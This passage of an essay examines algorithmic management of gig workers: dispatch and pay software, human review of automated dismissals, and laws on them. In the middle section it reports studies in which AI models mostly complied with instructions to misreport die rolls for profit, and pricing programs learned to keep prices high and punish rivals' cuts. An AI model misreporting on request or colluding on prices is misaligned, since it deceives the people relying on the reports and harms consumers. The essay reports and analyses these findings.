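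People at DoorDash also chose the reward, a weighted sum of how long customers wait and how much extra time couriers spend compared with a direct trip. Before the launch, Wu and colleagues varied these weights. The policy chose lower multipliers when they gave more weight to couriers' time and higher ones when they gave more to speed. This is unusually direct evidence that a learned policy follows the goal people give it, though in a system with only five possible actions. The launch had small effects. In a two-week trial across about 4,000 regions, the share of deliveries combined with others rose by half a percentage point, couriers spent about 1.3 seconds less on each delivery, and delivery times showed no clear change.

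A newer system at DiDi has fewer numbers that people can adjust by hand. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single trained model that replaced the predictions, the hand-written scoring formula and the matching algorithm. The model takes in all the waiting orders and available drivers and produces the full list of matches. It learned from past trips that drivers had accepted and nobody had cancelled. In two-week live tests in three cities, the share of requests that ended in a completed trip rose by 3.9% and drivers' income by 3.0%.

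This model has no λ for a manager to look up. An engineer who wanted to know how much revenue it trades for a minute's faster pickup would have to work that out from its behaviour. The staff still chose completed trips as its training examples and decided how heavily to weight predictions of acceptances and cancellations. They also kept separate rules for which matches are allowed, and the old system takes over if the model fails. But their choice of examples has consequences that might be hard to spot later. A completed trip counts as a success whether the driver was happy with the pay or took it because she was desperate.

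Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed sixteen gig workers in India, who received their orders and pay through an app but believed that human teams controlled the rules. Judging by the companies' own papers, human teams do control the rules. However, they don't consider each worker's particular case, and with a model like GenMatch they might struggle to say what all the rules are.

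### Pay at Uber

The dispatch papers describe what the companies wanted and, by their own account, what they got. For pay, there is evidence from the workers' side. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their data protection rights to get their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers.

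Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, in which software calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

Over the following year, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' own costs such as fuel. Those figures count all the time a driver spends logged in and available. Pay fell much less on Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting between jobs, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

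Uber's median cut rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was over half. The mean stayed at 25%, which supports the company's claim that its share has been stable. Yet the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. The mean can stay the same while Uber keeps more money because it now takes a larger percentage of the more expensive fares. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, which is 34%. Under the old fixed rate of 25%, it would have kept £12.50. In the United States, where drivers contributed their records through a tool called *FairFare* (2025), Uber's overall share was 30%.

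Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers could still use experience to predict what a trip would pay. They trained statistical models on trips from one year and used them to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2021 predicted 2022 well, but one trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023. A model trained on 2023 then did well on 2024, so the new system had a pattern that drivers might eventually learn. The size of the change between 2022 and 2023 is uncertain, because a model trained on 2017 also predicted 2023 fairly well, which is hard to explain if old knowledge had become useless.

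The researchers say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and more drivers would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The drivers were also volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

The study cannot show what goals Uber set for its software. In early 2024 the company's chief executive told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how individual drivers behaved. That is a business aim, and the objective function that serves it is secret. Someone at Uber may have decided to take a bigger share of expensive trips. Or someone may have set the system to increase revenue, and it may have detected that passengers on those trips would pay more and drivers would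 accept the same. The drivers' records would look alike in either case, but in the second, no person would have specifically chosen the larger cut.

### Prices nobody ordered

The best-known demonstration that software can arrive at such a result comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices against one another over repeated rounds in a simulated market with a few sellers. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given what has happened so far, and updates its estimates after each round.

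The programs consistently learned to charge more than competing sellers would, without communicating and though nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The high prices lasted because, if one program lowered its price, the others lowered theirs for a while as a punishment and then gradually returned to the old level.

For example, say two delivery platforms each charge a fee of €12 and make €60 a day. If one cuts its fee to €11, it takes customers from the other and makes €90 that day. The other responds by charging €10 for the next three days, the first has to match it, and both make €40 a day. Over the four days, the platform that cut its fee first makes €210, when it would have made €240 by keeping its fee at €12. After enough repetitions, a program that sets the fee will stop cutting it.

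When human managers agree to do this, it is called collusion and is usually illegal. Here the owners asked only for profit. It is uncertain how far the result applies to real markets, where conditions keep changing. Calvano and colleagues found that it held despite differences in costs and demand, more sellers and several kinds of uncertainty. Ballestero, in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that take turns setting prices and found a weaker effect. As the market became more uncertain, stable high prices gave way to price wars, although the programs still made more profit than under competition.

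*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), another simulation study, cites the American rental market as a reason to worry, since many landlords there set rents with software from one company, RealPage. That market differs from the simulations because people at RealPage designed a product for landlords and sold it to them. If rents rose as a result, the explanation need not be that separate programs each learned to collude on their own.

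Nobody in Calvano and colleagues' simulated firms chose to punish price cuts, so one could say that keeping prices high had become the programs' own goal. A human comparison makes this fairly persuasive. Suppose a company's directors tell a sales manager to raise profits, and he reaches a quiet understanding with a competitor. Most people would say that he wanted to keep prices high and that the scheme was his. The programs' behaviour also looks purposeful, since they give up profit today to respond to a competitor's cut. Someone who assumed that they were trying to keep prices up would predict their behaviour better than someone who knew only that their owners wanted profit.

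The sales manager, however, has wants that don't come from the directors. He may be after a bonus or a quiet life, and he could have refused. The programs keep prices high only because doing so has raised the one quantity their owners trained them to raise. If the owners subtracted a large penalty for every euro above cost and trained the programs again, the high prices should disappear, much as DoorDash's policy changed when Wu and colleagues changed its reward. By this test, a goal is the machine's own only if the machine would keep pursuing it after it stopped serving the purpose people set. The test doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute over what makes something an agent.

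The test has to allow for delay, because a program doesn't change the moment its owners change their minds. If they decide on Monday that they want low prices, a policy trained until Sunday will keep punishing price cuts until someone retrains it or switches it off. Until then, the strategy serves nobody's current purpose, but it is more like an old instruction that nobody has cancelled than a new goal. It would start to look like the machine's own goal if the owners tried to remove it and failed, which these simulations did not test.

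So the second view seems better for both pricing programs and dispatch systems, because a program that finds an unexpected way to make money is still making it for its owner. The first view is right that owners can't find the strategy by reading the instructions they gave. But this is a weaker excuse now, because the possibility of collusion has been in print since 2020. A company that runs pricing programs today, sees its margins rise and doesn't look into why has some responsibility for the result.

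### Asking for profit and getting cheating

People may even prefer not to know how the software meets their goal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and had to report each one. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, from one to six, whatever the die had shown.

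In the first study, some of the 597 participants made the reports themselves, and the rest delegated them to a machine in one of three ways. One group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows two, report two". Another chose whether to train the machine on example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The third group set the machine's goal with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five settings in between.

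About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. About 75% of those who wrote rules asked for honest reports, compared with about 50% of those who chose training examples and about 15% of those who set a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the figures among them were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" can't easily avoid noticing that they have told a machine to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference for money. The measure is a little harsh on the dial group, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and some of them may not have thought of it that way. But the results held up when the researchers repeated the test with different labels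 on the dial. The sums were also tiny, at most 60 cents in a round of ten rolls, so people with more to lose might behave differently.

This complicates the idea that nobody ordered the bad result. The participants never told the machine to misreport a roll, but they could guess that it would, and many seem to have found it easier to ask for cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. A manager who tells a dispatch system to lower the cost per delivery is in a similar position if she suspects it will offer less to the couriers who can't afford to refuse. Luna, an AI system that manages a shop, is instructed to make a profit, which leaves the method about as open as the dial does at its highest setting.

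In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who had written rules. The researchers found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The vagueness of the dial and the training examples therefore seems to affect cheating more than whether the agent is a machine.

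When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they were paid to comply. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded) overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions made them cheat less but usually didn't stop them. The depot supervisor who thought the 4.60 threshold was stupid might have refused to sack Nadia. A company that replaces him with software removes that possibility, so its own goals govern the courier's work more directly.

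## Who decides when a person reviews the software

A company that has replaced its supervisors with software can bring a person back by having someone approve the software's proposals. Nadia's platform may already work this way. If a clerk in another city opened her file at 16:04 and pressed a button, then a person formally dismissed her. How much the clerk actually decided depends on what he knew about her and how free he was to refuse.

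### Formal and real authority

Economists have a model of this situation, though they built it for human subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Top executives, for instance, have the right to turn down a division's project, but they often approve it without knowing much about it.

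In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent looks into the options and suggests one. At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. The principal has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise their own probability with more effort.

An informed principal picks the project that suits her best, whatever the agent suggested. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the project that suits him best, and she approves it because she expects to gain something from it and would get nothing by refusing. In these cases, which make up (1 − E)e of the total, she has formal authority and he has real authority. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

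Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth b to him. When he gets his way, she can expect only a share α of B, and when she gets hers, he can expect a share β of b. Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters. In the simplest version, both equal the probability that the two parties want the same project. The payoffs are then:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

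Agent: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − the cost of his effort

Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 couriers' accounts in a month. For 95% of them, it has enough data to propose closing the account, suspending it or leaving it alone, so e = 0.95. A reviewer acts for the company and can overrule any proposal, but he has time to read only one file in ten properly, so E = 0.10. He decides 100 cases, and the software's proposals decide 0.90 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 855. For the remaining 45, neither the reviewer nor the software has enough information to decide, so the outcome depends on the default. If flagged accounts close unless someone objects, those 45 couriers lose their work.

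The reviewer would look busier than this in the company's records. Suppose he and the software agree 80% of the time when both are informed (α = 0.8).

| What happened | Accounts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| He read the file and agreed with the software | 76 | Approved by a person |
| He read the file and disagreed | 19 | Overruled by a person |
| He read the file and the software had no proposal | 5 | Decided by a person |
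| He approved the proposal without reading the file | 855 | Approved by a person |
| He didn't read the file and the software had no proposal | 45 | Closed by default |

An auditor would find a person's approval on 931 accounts but could not tell the 76 that the approver had considered from the 855 that he hadn't.

The company may have little reason to change this. If the right decision on an account is worth £10 to it, the formula for the principal's payoff gives an extra £240 for having him read 200 files properly instead of 100. If each file takes ten minutes and his time costs £18 an hour, the extra reading costs £300. With better software, at an α of 0.95, the gain from those extra 100 files drops to about £98. Aghion and Tirole derived the general rule that a principal supervises less when she trusts the agent's choices more. Neither payoff includes Nadia's rent. The company counts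 a wrongly closed account as the loss of a courier, whom it can probably replace within days.

In the model, a principal endorses more bad proposals when he has too many subordinates to watch or has to decide in a hurry. Both results fit the clerk's job rather well. Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in overload, because a busy boss overrules less, and a human subordinate who expects to be overruled stops investigating. They concluded that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat too much to supervise. Software doesn't reduce its effort when it is likely to be overruled, so a company that overloads the clerk gains only the savings from employing fewer clerks.

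Some platforms close the account immediately and have a person review the decision only if the worker complains. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The agent acts without approval, and the principal can reverse his decision later at some cost, so she does so only when leaving the mistake would cost her more. If reinstating Nadia takes an hour of someone's time at £18, and having her back is worth £10, the company will leave a mistaken closure in place even after discovering it. The same reviewer therefore has less control when he reviews a closure afterwards than when he has to approve it first.

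### An agent without preferences

The model's agent may favour a project because it helps his career or saves him work, which is why the principal has to worry about his advice. A dispatch program has no career, and how much information it has depends on its engineers rather than its own effort. The agent's payoff therefore has no clear meaning for software, and neither does the part of the theory about motivating him.

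The first line still applies if α measures how well the software's objective matches what the company wants. The directors in Dublin wanted hot food and got a program that optimized for short pickups, so their α was below 1 even though the program wanted nothing. The arithmetic of the 855 cases also holds, since it depends only on one party having information and the other approving without reading.

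It is less obvious who has real authority in those 855 cases. By the definition, the software does, because it controls which couriers go. But if it only applies a threshold of 4.60, the manager who set the threshold knew what would happen to anyone at 4.58. She can reasonably claim to have decided Nadia's case before Nadia joined. If the software is a fraud detector that has learned patterns nobody at the company could describe, the manager can claim only to have decided that fraudsters should go. The clerk's job looks the same either way, but the fraud detector makes more of the decision itself.

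The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans adapted this line of work to AI in a 2020 paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer gives a decision either to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but an employee who expects the AI to decide has little reason to find out which option is better. An employer that needs the employee to find out is therefore more likely to leave the decision with the employee. The employer may even do better with an AI that is less reliable or somewhat biased, because the employee then has to keep paying attention. Few purchasing departments are likely to choose software on that basis. Still, the model implies that a reviewer's inattention is a predictable result of how the employer divides the work, so employers can plan for it.

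### What reviewers do

Aghion and Tirole suggested estimating real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that this count can mislead, because subordinates don't propose what the boss would reject. It can also mislead for software if engineers retrain the software on reviewers' past decisions. The software will then come to propose what reviewers usually approve, so a low rate of overruling will partly reflect the reviewers' influence. A low rate could equally mean that nobody reads the files.

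An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the software's advice while keeping the files comparable. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruiting 528 people online in the United States to screen job applicants. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. One applicant was plainly unqualified and served as a check on attention. The other four were about equally good. Two were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants could tell this from the applicants' names and their memberships of student and ethnic associations. Anyone who chose three of these four had to favour one group.

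The first round had no AI advice. In the other rounds, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had fixed them in advance. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased set recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

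| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased advice almost exactly. They departed from the severely biased advice only about one time in ten for high-status jobs, and slightly more often for low-status ones. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against them.

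These are large effects, but the study's design made it easy to agree with the AI. The four applicants were equally good, so nothing in a résumé contradicted the AI, and participants had to break the tie. Nobody's job depended on the result. Few participants were probably experienced recruiters, since the most common answer to a question about hiring and managing people was that they had done a little of it. A clerk who saw the eighteen-minute wait at the noodle bar in Nadia's file would have a specific reason to doubt the proposal, but if the file contained only her rating, he would have about as little to go on as the participants did.

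Most of the evidence from real decisions concerns judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see the recommendations. Several studies from 2025 found that people often overrode AI recommendations.

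The 70% is an upper limit on deference, because the judges would have reached some of the same decisions without the tool. It is also a poor guide to how a platform's reviewer would behave. Judges hear from both sides, and disagreeing with people is their job. A platform's reviewer may have a queue of files and a target for clearing it, and so would probably agree with the tool more often.

The review also reports that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. When researchers gave a statistical model additional information, it became better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges'. Perhaps the better judges were using relevant information that the algorithm didn't use. But some overrides looked worse than the algorithm's advice. Black offenders received longer sentences, and the review suggests that bias may have led judges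 to depart from the recommendations, so giving a person real authority to override an algorithm does not guarantee fair treatment.

In one laboratory study in the review, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases, far less than Wilson and colleagues' results would lead one to expect. This may be because they already had a prediction to defend, whereas the people screening résumés saw the advice and the files together. If that is right, a company could make its reviewers more independent by hiding the software's proposal until they had written down their own.

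There is little evidence about managers beyond surveys. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (Gilman, 2025) reports a survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which about 60% of managers said they relied on AI for decisions about their staff. Of these, 64% used it for dismissals, and only about 32% had formal training in using it ethically to manage people. A careers website is not an ideal pollster, and "relying on AI" could mean anything from accepting its recommendation to having it edit a letter. The survey is therefore better evidence that managers consult AI about dismissals than that they follow its advice.

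### More power over workers, less authority for managers

In *Algorithmic management in a work context*, Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue that these tools strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. Scheduling software in shops shows the first effect. It predicts how many customers will come and lets the shop hand out short shifts at short notice, which leaves staff with unstable pay and trouble arranging childcare. A manager with a paper rota would struggle to match staff to customers so closely.

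However, the same manager now announces the rota that the software draws up, a job she used to do herself. If the company rents the software from a vendor, she may be unable to adjust it or find out how it works. Jarrahi and colleagues cite research on recruiters whose AI tools found them new pools of candidates but gave them too little control over the criteria. The recruiters ended up just accepting the good suggestions, and some lost the chance to develop their own strategies.

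This loss could reinforce itself. People learn to judge cases by judging them, sometimes badly, and a manager who only approves proposals gets no practice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her E falls over the years even if her workload doesn't, because she gets less out of each file she reads. She keeps the right to overrule the software but knows less and less about when to use it. Jarrahi and colleagues also point out that apparent complacency may often be helplessness. A manager who expects trouble for departing from the system's advice has good reason not to look for grounds to do so.

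They based their argument on other people's studies and didn't measure how much authority managers had lost. Managers in the OECD's survey tended to report better decisions, partly because they felt more autonomous. Both could be true, since a manager may enjoy having the software take over the rota and the arguments about it, and feel freer, while deciding less about her staff.

This is unpleasant for the worker, because the organisation has more power over her than before and her manager is less able to help. A shop assistant who needs Thursday off for a funeral could once have asked her manager. The manager may still be sympathetic, but can't help if the software blocks the shift swap.

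### Where the law finds the decision

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can avoid the article by putting a person into the process, so courts have had to settle what counts as a human decision by asking whether that person did anything.

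In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers. In a related ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software produced.

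The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank refused a customer who had a poor one. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. Otherwise, it reasoned, a customer could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, having made no decision, wouldn't have to.

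Both courts in effect looked for real authority. They asked what had determined the outcome and gave little weight to who had the right to determine it. By this approach, the 855 unread approvals would probably count as the software's decisions, whatever the record showed. But neither court held the software responsible. Uber had to answer to its drivers, and SCHUFA to the people it scored. A court can therefore find in the same judgment, without contradiction, that a machine made a decision and that a company must account for it.

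Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn into national law, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must have enough people to oversee its systems, with the training and authority to override them, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers, including the self-employed, can demand written reasons and a review. The directive doesn't cover Nadia, who works in the UK, but a courier in Dublin would be able to ask why she had lost her account and get an answer from a person.

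Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's own law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described his bill as the first such law in the United States. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* summarises it a little too broadly as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but may still rely on one "primarily" if a person corroborates the result.

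The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that to corroborate a decision, the reviewer must check it against the information behind the software's output, or against other evidence such as personnel records and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports an employee for chronic absence. If her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer can't discipline her based on the report.

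This is a serious attempt to raise E, since a reviewer can't corroborate a file without opening it. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) goes further, saying reviewers must bring their own evidence. According to the National Law Review's more detailed account, the data the software used would be enough. The difference matters a lot in a case like Nadia's. A reviewer could look up her last hundred scores, find that they did average 4.58, and corroborate the output in a minute. A more conscientious reviewer might decide that the average was misleading because it included a score for cold noodles. The law seems to allow either approach, and courts may have to choose between them.

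Because the law uses the word "primarily", an employer that combines the software's score with a supervisor's impressions might also argue that it relied primarily on neither and so owed nobody a notice. The law probably wouldn't help Nadia either, because she is self-employed. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) analysed a March version that covered "deactivation" as well as dismissal. But according to the National Law Review, the new law doesn't cover independent contractors, whom a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have included. The law therefore protects only employees, although the practice is most common among people who aren't employees.

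### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with too little time still signs off on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the danger in this in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although he had little control over it, and so protects the system and its builders. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

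The clerk is in a similar position. Suppose that one of the 855 couriers was in hospital when her rating fell, and a newspaper finds out. The company can truthfully say that an employee approved the closure and had the right to refuse it. It can send him for retraining. It doesn't have to mention that it gave him time to read only one file in ten, and he looks careless because the record shows the same approval on every file.

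Without a reviewer, blame tends to spread among several people. *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy* (Stark and Pais, 2021) describes a loop in which customers rate workers, software turns the ratings into rankings, and people act on the rankings. At each stage, someone can deny responsibility. Nadia's customer can say he was only describing his dinner, and the company can say it only listened to its customers. Adding a clerk as a reviewer gives people someone to blame, which may suit the company even if he never changes a decision.

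The Amsterdam ruling is some evidence that pointing to human reviewers doesn't always deflect scrutiny from a company. When Uber pointed to its reviewers, the court asked what Uber had enabled them to do. But Elish's argument is mainly about how organisations and the public assign blame, and a clerk may lose his job over a bad closure long before any court examines his employer.

Defenders of human review reply that this argument applies only to bad review, and that a company can design a better process. Based on the model, a company can start by giving the reviewer fewer files and more time. It can show him what the software didn't see, such as the restaurant's delays and the courier's own account, and let him reach a view before he sees the software's proposal. It can also include some files with deliberate errors. If he catches six in ten, his E is about 0.6, and the company no longer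 has to estimate E from how often he approves proposals.

At E = 0.6 and with the software unchanged, the reviewer would settle 600 of the 1,000 accounts and the software 380, leaving 20 with no informed decider. This would transfer real control to the reviewer, but reading the 500 additional files would cost £1,500 and gain decisions worth £1,200 to the company. A platform that cares only about its own payoff would therefore refuse the extra review. That is a good argument for making review a legal duty, and a reason to expect companies to do it as cheaply as the law permits.

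Training looks like a weaker remedy than time and information. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations, like those employers use in bias training, before they screened the résumés. Those participants seemed to choose applicants who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

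Even an excellent reviewer has to follow his employer's rules. If the clerk had spent an hour on Nadia's file, he would have learned about the slow kitchen, but 4.58 would still have been less than 4.60. Unless the company let him count the kitchen's delay in her favour, he would have had to press the same button.

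## Who can stop, change or replace the software

The clerk couldn't change the 4.60 rule, but somebody above him at the company could lower the minimum, ignore scores for late food or scrap the rating system. Switching the software off raises three separate questions: whether the company has the legal right to, whether it could run the work afterwards, and whether it has any reason to. People sometimes confuse these when they say that a company can always switch its software off.

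Nadia's company has the right to stop using the software if it owns it, or if its contract with a vendor lets it leave. It has the practical ability if orders would still reach couriers the next morning, which depends on whether anyone there knows how to assign them. It has the incentive only if it expects to be better off without the software. A small platform run by former couriers might be able to assign orders by telephone but still be bound to a vendor for three years.

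Sometimes a company is legally responsible for a system that another company technically controls. Foodinho runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy and is responsible under Italian law for its riders' data, but a Spanish company in the same group owns the platform and supplies it to the subsidiaries as a standard tool. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), an order by Italy's data protection authority, the system listed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking a rider. Foodinho said it used neither reason in Italy, but it had to ask the Spanish company to remove them.

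Even within one company, the people who want the software gone may not be able to remove it. At Amazon, a new AI scheduling system reportedly did not work as hoped and caused trouble with managers (Fadilpasic, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, 2026). A manager who dislikes such a system may be sure she could run a shift without it, but someone higher up usually decides whether it stays.

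### What it costs to withdraw a system

A company that has the right to withdraw a system can be expected to use it when

H > S + M

where H is the harm the company expects to avoid, S is the cost of switching to something else, and M is the profit it loses by working without the software. H covers only harm to the company. Nadia's lost rent enters the sum if she sues, if couriers strike or if a newspaper takes an interest.

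Suppose Nadia's company expects that couriers who lose their accounts over the next year will sue and have a 40% chance of winning £600,000. If going back to human dispatchers would avoid the case, H would be £240,000. The cost of going back depends on how long the software has been running.

| Cost of returning to human dispatchers | After one year with the software | After five years |
|---|---|---|
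| Finding and training dispatchers | £30,000 | £150,000 |
| Rebuilding records | £20,000 | £250,000 |
| Lost profit | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Total | £200,000 | £1,000,000 |

After one year, the company withdraws the software because the old dispatchers still work elsewhere in the company and their spreadsheets are only a little out of date. After five years, the dispatchers have left, and nobody has written down which kitchens are slow on Fridays because the system keeps track of it. Rival platforms have also bought similar software, so customers who have to wait longer can switch to them. The company now keeps the software, and would do so even if the couriers were certain to win, because keeping it would then cost £600,000 and withdrawing it would cost £1 million.

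Companies sometimes hire people back. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by Forrester, a consultancy, that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, offshore or at lower wages. This is a forecast by a firm that sells advice, but if it is right, new dispatchers may cost less than the cost assumed in the table, though they would still have to learn about the kitchens.

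A company that wants to return to its old software may find the records harder to recover than the staff. In a lawsuit over riders' pay, a Milan court asked Foodinho for data on their shifts and on an incentive system it had abolished. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reports that the company's general manager for Italy told the court in January 2026 that the data no longer existed. The company had begun deleting it the previous May, on its privacy officer's instructions. He also said he didn't know how the old incentives had worked. The riders' lawyers called the explanation implausible, since such data had turned up in a similar case. A company facing claims for back pay also has an interest in losing the evidence. But if the manager was telling the truth, Foodinho would have had trouble returning to its previous software.

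Changing a setting is usually much cheaper than withdrawing a system. If Nadia's company lowered its minimum rating to 4.50 and this halved the couriers' chance of winning, the company would save £120,000 for perhaps an afternoon's work. Nadia, whose rating is 4.58, would keep her account. A company that can't afford to remove its software may still be able to decide what the software does to people. Most of the documented reversals are changes to settings.

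### Starbucks, twice

In August 2014 the *New York Times* published an article about Jannette Navarro, a single mother with a three-hour commute to a $9-an-hour job at Starbucks. Scheduling software produced her shifts, and she usually learned them three days ahead, which made it hard to find a babysitter. HuffPost reported that Starbucks announced changes for 130,000 workers one day after the article appeared.

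In an email to staff, Starbucks executive Cliff Burrows promised to upgrade the software to make hours steadier. According to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Starbucks vows to change unpredictable barista work schedule* (2015), he also promised to provide schedules a week in advance and stop having the same worker close a shop at night and open it the next morning. The promise probably required little of Starbucks, which kept the software. In *Starbucks’ Scheduling Changes are a Start, But We Need Public Policies*, Ben-Ishai noted that part of the announcement was a commitment to enforce policies the company already had.

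Store managers had to carry this out while also keeping labour costs down. A year later the Center for Popular Democracy (2015), a campaigning group, reported that employees across the country had seen little change. In *This Is Why Lines Have Gotten Longer At Starbucks* (2016), Farber reported that baristas were complaining that the scheduling system gave them fewer hours. Starbucks had the right to change its scheduling and evidently some ability to do so, but bad press raises H for a few weeks, while the company saves on wages every week.

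Starbucks later removed a different piece of software. In September 2025 it introduced an AI tool across North America that used a tablet's camera to count milk and syrup. The tool confused oat milk with dairy and missed some items, and Starbucks retired it after nine months, according to IBTimes UK's *Starbucks AI Inventory Tool Gets Booted*. The supplier, a 30-person start-up called NomadGo, learned of the decision on 3 April 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (2026).

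Starbucks lost the benefit of several years' development, but switching was easy because staff had kept counting other stock by hand. The tool didn't manage anyone, so the case is weak evidence about bosses, but it suggests that a company can keep S low by leaving some of the work to people.

### Changes under orders

Foodinho's changes came more slowly. In June 2021 the Italian data authority fined it €2.6 million, partly because riders had no way to contest an algorithm's decision or have a person review it. GRC World Forums reported that the company had 60 days to make most of the required changes.

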